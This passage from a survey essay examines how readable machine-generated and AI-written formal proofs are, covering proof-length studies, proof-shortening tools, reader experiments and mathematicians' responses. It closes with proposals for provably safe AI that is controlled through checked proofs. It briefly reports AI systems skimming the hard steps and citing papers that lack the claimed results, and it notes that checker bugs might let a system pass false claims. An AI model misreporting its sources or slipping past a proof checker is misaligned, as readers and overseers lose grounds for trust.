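The Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's large public collection, contains more than 90,000 calls to `metis`, according to Bartl and colleagues. Nearly all of these probably came from Sledgehammer, because it is hard for a person to guess which lemmas `metis` will need. The number of Sledgehammer's proofs must be higher still because, as *Thor* (2022) points out, the tool also produces calls to `simp`, `auto` and `blast`, which look the same as calls people wrote.

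So opaque steps are normal in proofs that people wrote and other people accepted. We can't tell from the counts whether these steps make the proofs harder to understand. Authors tend to automate what they find boring, so a proof with many automated steps may just have many boring parts.

### Semi-intelligible proofs

Sledgehammer's creators originally wanted it to explain its proofs. Lawrence Paulson and Kong Woei Susanto built a prototype that translated a prover's output, one inference at a time, into Isar, Isabelle's language for structured, readable proofs. *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, by Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, reprints the prototype's output for the claim about unions. The proof takes six lines to assume the claim is false and six more to prepare a contradiction. One of these lines states that Z lies inside v, or the union of Y and Z is not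 X, or Y does not lie inside X. The generated text was also often syntactically wrong, and users didn't want it in their work. Since one call to `metis` was usually enough, the developers shelved the idea for a time.

Blanchette and colleagues revived it with a module that first turns a proof by contradiction into a direct proof. Suppose a prover has to derive C from A. It may assume that C is false, deduce that B is false, and then contradict this by deriving B from A. The module reverses the step that relied on the assumption, so the new proof derives B from A and then C from B. More complicated proofs may have to split into cases. The module then merges trivial steps and tests different tactics for those that remain.

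The module became part of Isabelle, but in 2025 Bartl and colleagues still listed it as an experimental feature. In one of their test runs, outside provers found 3,373 proofs. Sledgehammer turned 3,172 of them into one-line calls and only 37 into Isar proofs, because it tries Isar only when a single line fails. These numbers show that the developers gave priority to brevity, but they don't measure how readable the Isar proofs are.

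Bartl and colleagues offer a more modest explanation by showing the values that `metis` substituted into each lemma. In their example, an ordering has a least element ⊥ and a greatest element ⊤, and the goal is to prove that if ⊥ is not below ⊤, then any two elements a and b are equal. Sledgehammer proves this from two facts, though it's not obvious how: nothing is above ⊤, and every element other than ⊥ is above ⊥. The substitutions show that the proof first applies the second fact to ⊤, which gives ⊤ = ⊥. Nothing is therefore above ⊥, so applying the second fact to a and b shows that both equal ⊥.

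This helps, and it takes less than a third of a second on average. Yet Sledgehammer normally shows the substitutions only when a proof would fail without them. Bartl and colleagues considered it too disruptive to show them every time, since most users are satisfied with the shorter call.

A recent Lean tool has similar trouble. The tool, described in *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (Clune, Barbosa and Avigad, 2026), takes useful facts from an outside solver's run and writes them into a Lean script that users can edit. In one example, a function f on the integers never takes the same value twice, f(x) is its smallest value, and the goal is to show that f(x) is strictly smaller than every other value. A person would say that for any y other than x, f(y) is at least f(x) and can't equal it. The generated script is a proof by contradiction that uses three arithmetic lemmas, one with a variable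 called `BOUND_VARIABLE_4962`. Clune and colleagues admit that the script is "not very easy to read" and print a cleaner version, which the tool can't yet produce by itself.

### Hiding the routine or hiding the idea

Macbeth, who helps maintain Mathlib, thinks that automation can make proofs easier to understand. In her talk, she recommends proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope. She had argued this at greater length in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics* (Macbeth, 2024).

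One of her examples concerns the Chebyshev polynomials, which begin 1, x, 2x² − 1 and continue by the rule Tₙ₊₂ = 2xTₙ₊₁ − Tₙ. They satisfy

2TₘTₘ₊ₖ = T₂ₘ₊ₖ + Tₖ.

The usual proof is an induction on m whose main step is a chain of five equalities. A reader can check each one and still not see how anyone thought of them. Macbeth's version for Mathlib lists the facts the step needs: three uses of the rule, and two earlier cases of the formula, one with m + 1 and k + 1 in place of m and k, the other with m and k + 2. It then calls a Gröbner basis algorithm, a standard method for deciding whether one polynomial equation follows from others. Choosing those two cases is the only part that takes any thought, and the automated proof shows this choice explicitly, while it is hard to see in the chain of equalities.

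Another example from her talk is less clear-cut. A 1990 contest problem asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) = 2/(x² − 10x − 69).

Macbeth's proof clears the denominators and uses the algorithm to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0, so x is 13. A contestant would notice that x² − 10x occurs three times, write u for the first denominator, and solve 1/u + 1/(u − 16) = 2/(u − 40), which gives u = 10. The automated proof works without this trick. A student who learns the trick can use it on other equations, even if it arguably only saves work that a computer can do easily.

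Macbeth's most extreme example is a theorem from quantum mechanics, which states that nobody can colour every direction in space red or green so that any three mutually perpendicular directions include exactly one green. A set of 33 directions is enough to prove it. Asher Peres used four symmetries to reduce the problem to one case, then followed a chain of forced colours to a contradiction. John Harrison's formal proof does not use the symmetries. It tries both colours for some direction, fills in the colours that follow, and repeats this until every branch ends in a contradiction. Macbeth finds Harrison's proof easier to grasp because its procedure is simpler.

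The recipe is simpler, but it describes how the computer checked the theorem, not why no colouring exists. Running a SAT solver on the chessboard with two missing corners is just as simple, but anyone who stopped there would miss the argument from colours. Macbeth's preference is easier to defend here because Peres's chain of forced colours doesn't seem to contain any particular insight either.

An automated step is easier to follow when the reader can tell beforehand what the tool will do. Macbeth says that in the Chebyshev proof, the reader can see that the goal is the kind of problem the algorithm solves. The same is true of `lia` and whole-number arithmetic. Readers can't tell this from a call to `grind` or `metis`, and `nlinarith` may have found the one product that makes the proof work without showing it. Mathlib's maintainers have been replacing some tactics based on `aesop` with narrower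 ones. *Growing Mathlib* gives speed as the reason, but if Macbeth is right, the change also helps readers.

AI systems call automation more often than people do, which is the main reason Aryal found OpenAI's proofs longer than Mathlib's. In the AI-written proofs that Macbeth examined, the model often seemed not to account for the strength of its tactics. It wrote out many steps that `linarith` or `simp` could have done alone. Macbeth's versions of the same proofs are much shorter.

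## Measured differences between AI-written and human-written proofs

Macbeth based her criticism of AI-written proofs on a few examples. Other researchers have compared thousands of proofs by counting steps, repeated passages and citations, or by measuring how closely the code follows Mathlib's style. These methods measure understanding only indirectly. For example, Zagier's one-sentence proof would score well on length but still baffles people.

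### 96 projects compared with Mathlib

In October 2026 Aryal compiled 96 projects, containing about 36,000 theorems, against the version of Mathlib that OpenAI had used. The projects were drawn at random from the 524 in OpenAI's public library. Mathlib alone is an awkward human baseline because reviewers shorten and polish its proofs before accepting them, so Aryal added a second baseline of research projects on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and on turning a sphere inside out. Each of these aimed at a particular result, as most AI-written projects do.

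Aryal first compared the source text. A simple statistical model trained on Mathlib needed 5.15 bits per word or symbol to encode Mathlib code outside its training data, and 7.00 bits for OpenAI's code. The names of lemmas, definitions and assumptions accounted for 76% of the gap. Human research code needed 6.67 bits, but the parts intended for later inclusion in Mathlib needed 5.15. So this test mostly detects whether an author follows Mathlib's conventions.

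Proof terms show more of the reasoning, but the collections prove different theorems. To make the terms comparable, Aryal erased the names in each step, reduced each proposition to its outermost symbol, and marked each assumption as used never, once or more than once. Every use of the rule "if a = b and b = c, then a = c" then looks the same, whatever a, b and c are. Aryal called these stripped steps "gestures" and compared how often each project used the 300 most common.

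OpenAI's mix of gestures is 280 bits from Mathlib's by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Random samples of 96 Mathlib projects are typically 49 bits from the rest of Mathlib, so OpenAI's distance is 5.8 times the normal variation. Tactics account for about a third of that distance. If each call to automation counts as a single step, the ratio falls to 3.7. The same change lowers the ratio for human research code from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the range of chance. Some of OpenAI's remaining distance may come from its choice of subjects, because Aryal didn't compare gestures within each area of mathematics.

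### Useless claims and unnamed repetitions

Aryal's other measures compare each proof with a version of itself that has no intermediate claims, the cuts of proof theory. Here is an example adapted from Aryal's:

```
example (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The proof uses the claim `hxz` only once, so putting the argument for `hxz` directly into the last line makes the proof term smaller. Among proofs of at least ten steps, 40% of OpenAI's and 13% of Mathlib's are larger with their intermediate claims than without them. Like `hxz`, such claims may still help a reader follow the proof.

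Authors can also leave out claims that would have saved space. To measure this, Aryal removed every intermediate claim and searched the result for identical passages. This shows how much smaller the proof could be if the author proved each repeated passage once and reused it, whenever doing so saves space. Aryal then calculated how much of this possible saving the author's own claims achieve, as a share of the total.

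| Collection | Proofs larger with their claims | Share of saving achieved | Same, in proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| Human research code | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Gauss, sphere packing | 50% | 14% | 33% |

Gauss's low score agrees with the sphere packing team's complaint that it often repeated an argument instead of writing a lemma.

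Aryal's figures imply that naming repeated passages would save little, shrinking OpenAI's proofs by about 8% on average and Mathlib's by less than 3%. The claims that aren't useless save roughly 2.4% in OpenAI's proofs and 2% in Mathlib's. OpenAI's share of the possible savings is lower because its proofs contain more repetition, much of it written by tactics. The last column of the table is the fairer comparison, since no author can name a passage inside a tactic's output.

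Aryal's search also finds only exact repetitions. In the ladder proof, the lemma "from any rung x, one can reach x + 2" saves steps because the proof applies it to different rungs. Aryal's measure misses this kind of saving, though general lemmas are often the ones people remember and reuse.

### Differences that the controls removed

In the median OpenAI project, a theorem takes 27 steps, compared with 18.5 in Mathlib. Most of the difference comes from automation, which OpenAI's proofs call in 21% of cases and Mathlib's in 4%. Human research code is about as long as OpenAI's, at 29 steps. It also has about as many unused assumptions (14%, compared with OpenAI's 12% and Mathlib's 8%) and unused claims. Humans and AI may both write this way when working towards one result. But OpenAI's proofs have more intermediate claims than either human collection, at 1.20 per 100 steps compared with 0.64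 in human research code and 0.36 in Mathlib.

Aryal also found that separately stated lemmas seemed to save more in the first 67 OpenAI projects than in Mathlib, but the difference was no longer significant when the sample grew to 94 projects.

Claude Code wrote all the study's software under Aryal's direction, so Aryal tested the software against theorems of proof theory. By one theorem, only certain kinds of cut can create new cuts when removed. At first, more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs appeared to violate it because of errors in the software, which, for example, did not recognise that "s is a subset of t" is by definition an implication. After the corrections, no proof in any collection violated the theorem.

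The human research baseline is still small, with 11 compiled projects from two efforts. The figures for Gauss are also less certain than those for OpenAI, because 20% of Gauss's theorems no longer compiled under the newer Mathlib, and longer proofs were more likely to fail.

### Euclid from the ground up

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared human and AI proofs of the same theorems. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary English. Claude Opus 4.6 did so three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could cite. It didn't receive the human proof, though it had probably seen the *Elements* in training. The human baseline was Thomas Heath's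 English translation, with a record of what each proof cites.

The overlap between two proofs is the number of items that both cite, divided by the number that at least one cites. It averaged 0.68 between two Opus runs but 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath's text. Proofs by different models were also generally closer to one another than to Heath's.

About 40% of Opus's citations are to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Proposition 18 of Book V is that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The two proofs of it have no citations in common. Heath's proof assumes the opposite and uses three earlier propositions to reach a contradiction. Opus's proof works directly from Euclid's definition, by which a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater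 than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is respectively greater than, equal to or less than nd.

A direct check from this definition compares m(a + b) with nb:

- If n is no greater than m, then m(a + b) is always the larger. The same is true of m(c + d) and nd.
- If n is greater than m, subtract mb from both sides. This leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b, and by assumption the result is the same as for mc and (n − m)d.

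This is arguably easier to understand than the proof by contradiction, so starting from definitions does not always make a proof more obscure.

Much of the gap in citations also arises because Heath often leaves postulates and common notions unstated. An AI judge classified the Opus proofs, and two mathematicians checked part of its work. About 68% of the proofs followed the same path as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited, 27% took a different path, and the rest cited exactly the same items. Even in the proofs that took a different path, nearly half of the extra citations were to results that Heath's proof uses indirectly.

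Still, the models cited earlier propositions than Heath did, and telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later results had almost no effect. Its overlap with Heath rose slightly when it could look up the wording of theorems from earlier books, so part of the pattern may come from how the experiment presented those theorems. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to make proofs harder to read but didn't test this on readers.

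### Making AI proofs shorter

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten AI-written proofs partly because people find them hard to understand. A system called Seed-Prover wrote a 4,357-line Lean solution to one 2025 IMO problem, 16 times as long as the informal version.

ProofOptimizer first deletes tactics that change nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model starts again from the shortest valid proof. The model learned from its own successful attempts, without human examples. The reductions were large:

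| Source of proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly contest problems | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 87% |
| PutnamBench, university contest problems | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57% |
| Seed-Prover, four IMO 2025 problems | 22,665 tokens | 11,737 tokens | 49% |

The 4,357-line proof shrank by 44%, so it is probably still about nine times as long as the informal version.

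Gu and colleagues tested shortened proofs only for their benefits to machines. A model trained on the shortened proofs scored 2% higher on miniF2F, and 28% of the shortened proofs ran at least one and a half times as fast. Some ran much more slowly, usually because a brute-force search had replaced a longer but faster argument that a reader might have learned from.

An earlier system, ImProver, prompted GPT-4o to rewrite proofs and showed it what remained to be proved after each step. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for the same job and added two goals, using more intermediate claims and naming fewer lemmas. They tested it on human-written proofs, where there was less to remove. It shortened these proofs by about a third of a tactic per theorem on average, slightly less than the original ImProver did. On AlphaProof's solution to the hardest 2024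 IMO problem, it reduced the named lemmas from 18 to 15, which Ahuja and colleagues call negligible.

These goals can conflict with readability and with one another. In one example, ImProver 2 replaced a proof's only two named lemmas with calls to `simp` and `aesop`, but lemma names are often a reader's best clue to what an automated step does. A new intermediate claim that the proof uses once counts as an improvement for ImProver 2 but as waste in Aryal's study. Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies and did not ask the maintainers of proof libraries which versions they preferred.

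*Lean Refactor* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves rewriting strategies to shorten research-level and competition proofs. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) tests another agent on a set of 60 proofs, where length, the compute needed for checking, and compatibility with different Lean versions all matter.

### Breaking proofs into reusable lemmas

*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that proof length is a poor target because it rewards compression over useful lemmas. The paper's tool picks out passages from an AI-written proof, generalises them into lemmas, proves the lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them. A second language model advises on which passages matter and how to generalise them.

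The main example is a 1968 Putnam problem about compact sets of rational numbers. The problem is to show that for any sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of such sets, some compact set of rational numbers is not contained in any Kₙ. For each n, there is a rational number qₙ outside Kₙ but within 1/(n + 1) of 0. These numbers converge to 0, and a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact, so the numbers qₙ and 0 form a compact set. No Kₙ contains this set, because qₙ is not in Kₙ.

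The original AI-written proof buried this idea in a long step-by-step argument that the last set is compact. Proof-Refactor added two lemmas that other proofs could also use. The first is that every non-empty open set of rationals has a point outside any given compact set, and the second is that a sequence whose nth term is within 1/(n + 1) of x converges to x. A Mathlib theorem then proves compactness in one line. The proof shrank from 86 lines to 52, and its structure now matches the explanation above.

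It is less clear how often the tool does this well. On 96 PutnamBench proofs, an AI judge gave the tool's versions an average of 4.18 for human readability, compared with 3.67 for versions by a simpler Claude Code agent. But in a later test on fewer problems, the tool lost 52% of its comparisons and won 39%, even though its average score was higher. Human reviewers preferred the same version as the judge on 75% of the 28 problems they reviewed, where guessing would give about 50%. The reviewers rated code quality, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the mathematics better.

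A proof can also become easier to follow without getting shorter. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) compare a reader to an audience watching a lecturer write results on a blackboard and erase them when they are no longer needed. Suppose a proof derives C from A, B and "A implies that B implies C". If the lecturer writes B first, it takes up space while the audience deals with A, and the board holds three results at once. If B comes last, the board never holds more than two.

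Lindsay and colleagues reordered the steps of 47,248 proofs in Metamath, a proof assistant whose files list steps in an order that suits the checker. In one proof, the first step produced a fact that was not used until 47 steps later. Moving it and other steps lowered the maximum number of results a reader must keep in mind at once from 9 to 6. The sum of this number over all steps, their proxy for a reader's sustained effort, fell from 224 to 137. Across the proofs that use some result more than once, the best methods reduced this sum by about a quarter on average. They did not test the new versions on readers, and they doubt that reordering noticeably helps when even the best order leaves many results to keep in mind.

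## Experiments and surveys with human readers

Developers of tools that shorten or reorder proofs have mostly measured the proofs themselves. Others have studied readers, by asking mathematicians which of two proofs explains a theorem better or by having experts grade AI-written proofs. In essays, a survey and an open letter, mathematicians have also described what they want from proofs. These sources show what mathematicians value, but not how well they understand a particular proof.

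### Nine proofs of one theorem

Philosophers usually rely on their own judgement about which proofs explain. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) instead asked 38 research mathematicians, 16 from the University of Auckland and 22 from Rutgers, to assess proofs of one theorem. It states that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Moving everything to the left gives x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0, which factorises as (x − 1)²(x − 4) = 0.

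Each mathematician saw 20 random pairs of proofs side by side and chose the proof in each pair that better explained why the theorem holds. Together they made 760 choices. The researchers used pairs because people compare two things more consistently than they rate one thing on a scale. They told participants not to focus on how a particular audience would receive the proof.

A statistical model then gave each proof a score. If two proofs have scores s and t, the chance that a mathematician prefers the first is eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ), so a proof that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

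| Proof | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Factorises the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | Simply states the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x by y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Makes the same argument as Elementary, in more detail | −0.18 |
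| Taylor series | Expands the function as a Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube of side x into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Finds solutions very near 1 and 4 by computer | −2.70 |

Mejía Ramos and colleagues measured agreement by splitting the mathematicians into two random halves, scoring the proofs separately for each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. Over many splits, the correlation averaged 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pure and applied mathematicians also gave very similar scores.

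The correlation is strong evidence that two groups of mathematicians would rank these proofs in nearly the same way. Individuals agree less than groups do, since averaging hides their differences. Under the model, only about 57% of mathematicians would choose the Elementary proof over the One-line proof. The two very unpopular proofs also raise the correlation, because any two groups that dislike both will have similar scores.

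An earlier study found much less agreement. In 2016 Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein had 112 mathematicians rate how well each of 20 adjectives described a single proof. "Explanatory" was not one of the adjectives, and the participants had nothing to compare the proof with, so the two results don't contradict each other.

People who aren't mathematicians may judge simple arithmetic explanations by criteria similar to those of professional mathematicians. Johnson, Johnston and colleagues concluded this after finding that people prefer "9 ÷ 3 = 3 because 3 × 3 = 9" to "3 × 3 = 9 because 9 ÷ 3 = 3".

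### What the choices mean for theories of explanation

The Elementary and Two-column proofs factorise the equation in the same way, but according to the model, about 85% of mathematicians would prefer the Elementary proof. This is a problem for theories such as Steiner's, in which a proof's explanatoriness depends on the mathematical properties it uses and not on who reads it. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the Two-column proof hinders readers who already know algebra. If so, the participants took readers into account despite the instructions.

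If explanation is defined by what a reader gains, the participants probably agreed so much because they all understand polynomials about equally well. Readers should then agree less about proofs in specialised fields, which this experiment didn't test. For example, an AI-written research proof that one specialist finds clear may be opaque to a mathematician in a neighbouring field.

On Lange's account, a theorem this unremarkable may leave nothing for a proof to explain, yet the participants were consistent about which proof explained it best. Lange could reply that they had to choose a proof and may have chosen the clearest one. Their preference for the Elementary proof over the Two-column proof gives this reply some support.

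Philosophers often use pictures as examples of explanatory proofs, and many have said that proofs by contradiction don't explain. Here the Contradiction proof would beat the Visual one about 94% of the time, though one example of each can't settle the general question. The Experimental proof's low score is also weak evidence about computer proofs, because that proof finds the solutions only approximately and so doesn't prove the theorem.

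### How to test whether someone understood a proof

A reader can prefer a proof without understanding it well, so researchers in mathematics education test comprehension with questions. In 2012 Mejía Ramos and colleagues proposed seven types of question, three about individual statements and steps and four about the proof as a whole.

One proof that √2 is not a fraction starts by assuming that √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b, which gives a² = 2b². Squaring a number doubles how often each prime appears in its factorisation, so a² has an even number of 2s and 2b² has an odd number. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so a² and 2b² can't be equal.

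A question about a single step might be why 2b² contains an odd number of 2s, or why the proof starts by assuming that √2 is a fraction. To test understanding of the whole proof, a teacher could ask for:

- a one-sentence summary;
- the count of 2s on each side when a = 12 and b = 8 (four in 144 and seven in 128);
- a similar proof for √3;
- the point where the argument fails for √4.

In the last case 4b² contains an even number of 2s, so there is no contradiction.

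These questions overlap with Avigad's list of abilities. For machine-made proofs, the questions about the whole proof matter most. Lean can display the goal before and after each tactic, so a patient reader could justify any single step of a long proof and still be unable to summarise the proof.

### Thirty referees and AI-written proofs

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

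The referees also repeatedly found that the AI systems worked through routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes with no more justification than "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. These criticisms had little effect on the grades, because the organisers told referees not to place a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition.

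In the third round, in October 2026, referees scored solutions from five systems separately for correctness, exposition and attribution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but First Proof (2026) reported that a third of the system's answers had negative average scores for exposition, and called exposition "generally weak". Four of ProofCouncil's other answers, however, received full marks for exposition, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

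These scores are the best evidence here of what experts think of AI-written proofs, but ten problems is a small sample. The referees also had to check the proofs for errors, while someone reading a proof that Lean has already accepted can concentrate on the ideas. And the referees judged how well the AI systems had written, but nobody tested how well the referees had understood the proofs.

### An experiment with a readable and an opaque proof

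None of these studies compares what people understand after reading a clear proof and after reading an opaque, computer-checked one. The Equational Theories Project has produced suitable proofs for such a comparison. Vampire's 62-step proof that law 650 implies law 448 is unintelligible, while Kinyon's 24-step proof shows that law 650 makes the operation always return its left input.

Researchers could randomly assign readers one of the two proofs, tell them all that a computer has checked it, and give them all the same amount of time. They could then ask whether law 650 also implies x = x ⋄ (y ⋄ y), and whether it implies x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. Readers who have seen why the original implication holds can answer both questions immediately. Law 650 does imply the first equation, but the second fails whenever there is more than one element.

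A third group should receive only the theorem and the assurance that it is true. Some people will work out why the theorem is true without any proof, and without this group the researchers might credit the opaque proof with understanding that readers reached on their own. Letting some readers question an AI model about the proof would also be useful, since many people would do this in practice. The researchers should repeat the test with other theorems, and retest the same readers some weeks later to see what they remember.

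Finding enough readers would be difficult. An experiment needs about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Mejía Ramos and colleagues recruited 38 mathematicians for a much less demanding task. Students could take part if the theorems were elementary. The experiment would need fewer people if each person read a clear proof of one theorem and an opaque proof of another.

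### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without getting what mathematicians want. He ends with five stages:

1. Someone solves the problem.
2. Someone verifies the solution.
3. The authors explain it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
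5. It becomes part of the standard theory that students learn.

A proof assistant carries out the second stage. Tao argues that the stages used to happen together, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on every stage. AI systems speed up the first two stages much more than the others, so verified proofs will pile up faster than people can digest them. He reports that a website of Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check.

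Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these tell readers where to slow down. His evidence is his own experience of struggling through papers by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which helped him understand how Bourgain thought. The claim is plausible, but other readers may have given up on Bourgain. An experiment like the one above could test the claim by giving some readers the original proof and others a smoothed version.

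Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Three months later, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis became such a case. Mathematicians began using the theorem within two days, so "incomplete" is best understood to mean that work remains, not that the theorem is in doubt.

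Tao recommends the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 as a starting point for new rules. It came out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, keeping credit and responsibility with people, and providing formal proofs where feasible to help reviewers. Collas observes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that in August OpenAI followed the declaration by not claiming human authorship for its ten results, but named nobody readers could ask about them.

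Collas considers human understanding the real product of mathematics and theorems only its residue. He also thinks nobody can count understanding, because counting the people who have grasped an idea measures only how far it has spread. A comprehension test has the same limit, but it can show whether a particular proof conveys an idea to its readers, which is what people need to know about a machine-made proof.

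### The medallists' letter and the younger mathematicians

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao and Scholze, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they argue that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies have turned it into a target. They also say that new ideas need mathematicians to develop and teach them, and that students learn to do research by working on problems themselves.

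The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. This shows wide support, but not what share of mathematicians agree, since nobody counted those who read it and chose not to sign. Timothy Gowers was among those who chose not to sign. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story about learning from a problem he couldn't solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 give 7, 19, 37, 61, then 12, 18, 24, then 6, 6. He discovered that repeated differences of nth powers always reach a constant, n!, which is 6 for cubes.

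Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of people will likewise interpret what AI systems produce. The comparison is fair as long as people do interpret it, because a machine-made proof may have parts that nobody has ever understood, whereas the people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part.

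*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs, who lack the medallists' secure careers. It collected 268 anonymous responses from almost 60 institutions, all before the Riemann hypothesis proof was released. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of respondents had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the pace of AI was reducing their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

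The survey began as a questionnaire for the researchers' department at MIT and spread from there, so the respondents are not a random sample, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The percentages describe the respondents' plans and feelings about AI, not how much mathematics they learned from it. Someone who dislikes using a model may still understand a proof better after asking it questions.

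## What safety arguments expect from checkable proofs

People who want to use machine-checked proofs for AI safety tend to make one of two claims, and some make both. One is that AI systems become interpretable if they reason in symbols that people can inspect. The other is that people don't need to understand an AI system, however opaque, as long as it proves that its actions are safe.

### Symbolic output and interpretability

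Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) divides the history of AI into waves. The knowledge-based systems of the 1980s were well-founded but inefficient, and the data-driven systems that followed are efficient but unsound. The third wave should combine the two. Garcez and Lamb had already used this name in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020).

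*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* cites the "unsatisfactory lack of explainability" of current AI as a reason to change approach. It proposes knowledge extraction, which derives explicit rules from a trained network so that people could "interpret, ask what-if questions and if necessary intervene in the AI system". Suppose a bank extracts the rule "refuse anyone who has missed two payments" from a network that handles loan applications. A customer can ask what would have happened after one missed payment, and a regulator can object to the rule. The rule makes the network interpretable if it is short and the network follows it.

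Using symbols guarantees neither condition. The SAT certificate for Pythagorean triples is entirely symbolic and takes up 200 terabytes. A short rule may match the network only roughly, and it often fails on the unusual cases that people ask about. Somebody has to measure the mismatch before anyone can rely on the rule. A formal proof written by an AI system helps even less, because it is about a theorem or a program, not the system that wrote it.

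### Safety proofs from inscrutable systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose controlling an AI system's actions because, they observe, its computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People would define formal guardrails, and the system would have to prove that each action it recommends stays within them. Even an inscrutable system could meet this demand, so people wouldn't need to understand how it works. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. They call this approach the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence.

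The kernel bugs of 2026 show that a capable system might still get a particular checker to accept a false statement. But people can repair checkers, so this objection is weaker than the ones about what the proofs establish.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of similar proposals with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
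- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that some AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They want to require developers to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

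Programmers have made the same argument about ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks that AI agents have created much of the demand for verification, because people don't fully understand the programs that the agents write. A proof gives people a reason to rely on such a program, even though they still don't fully understand it.

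### A tank that never overflows

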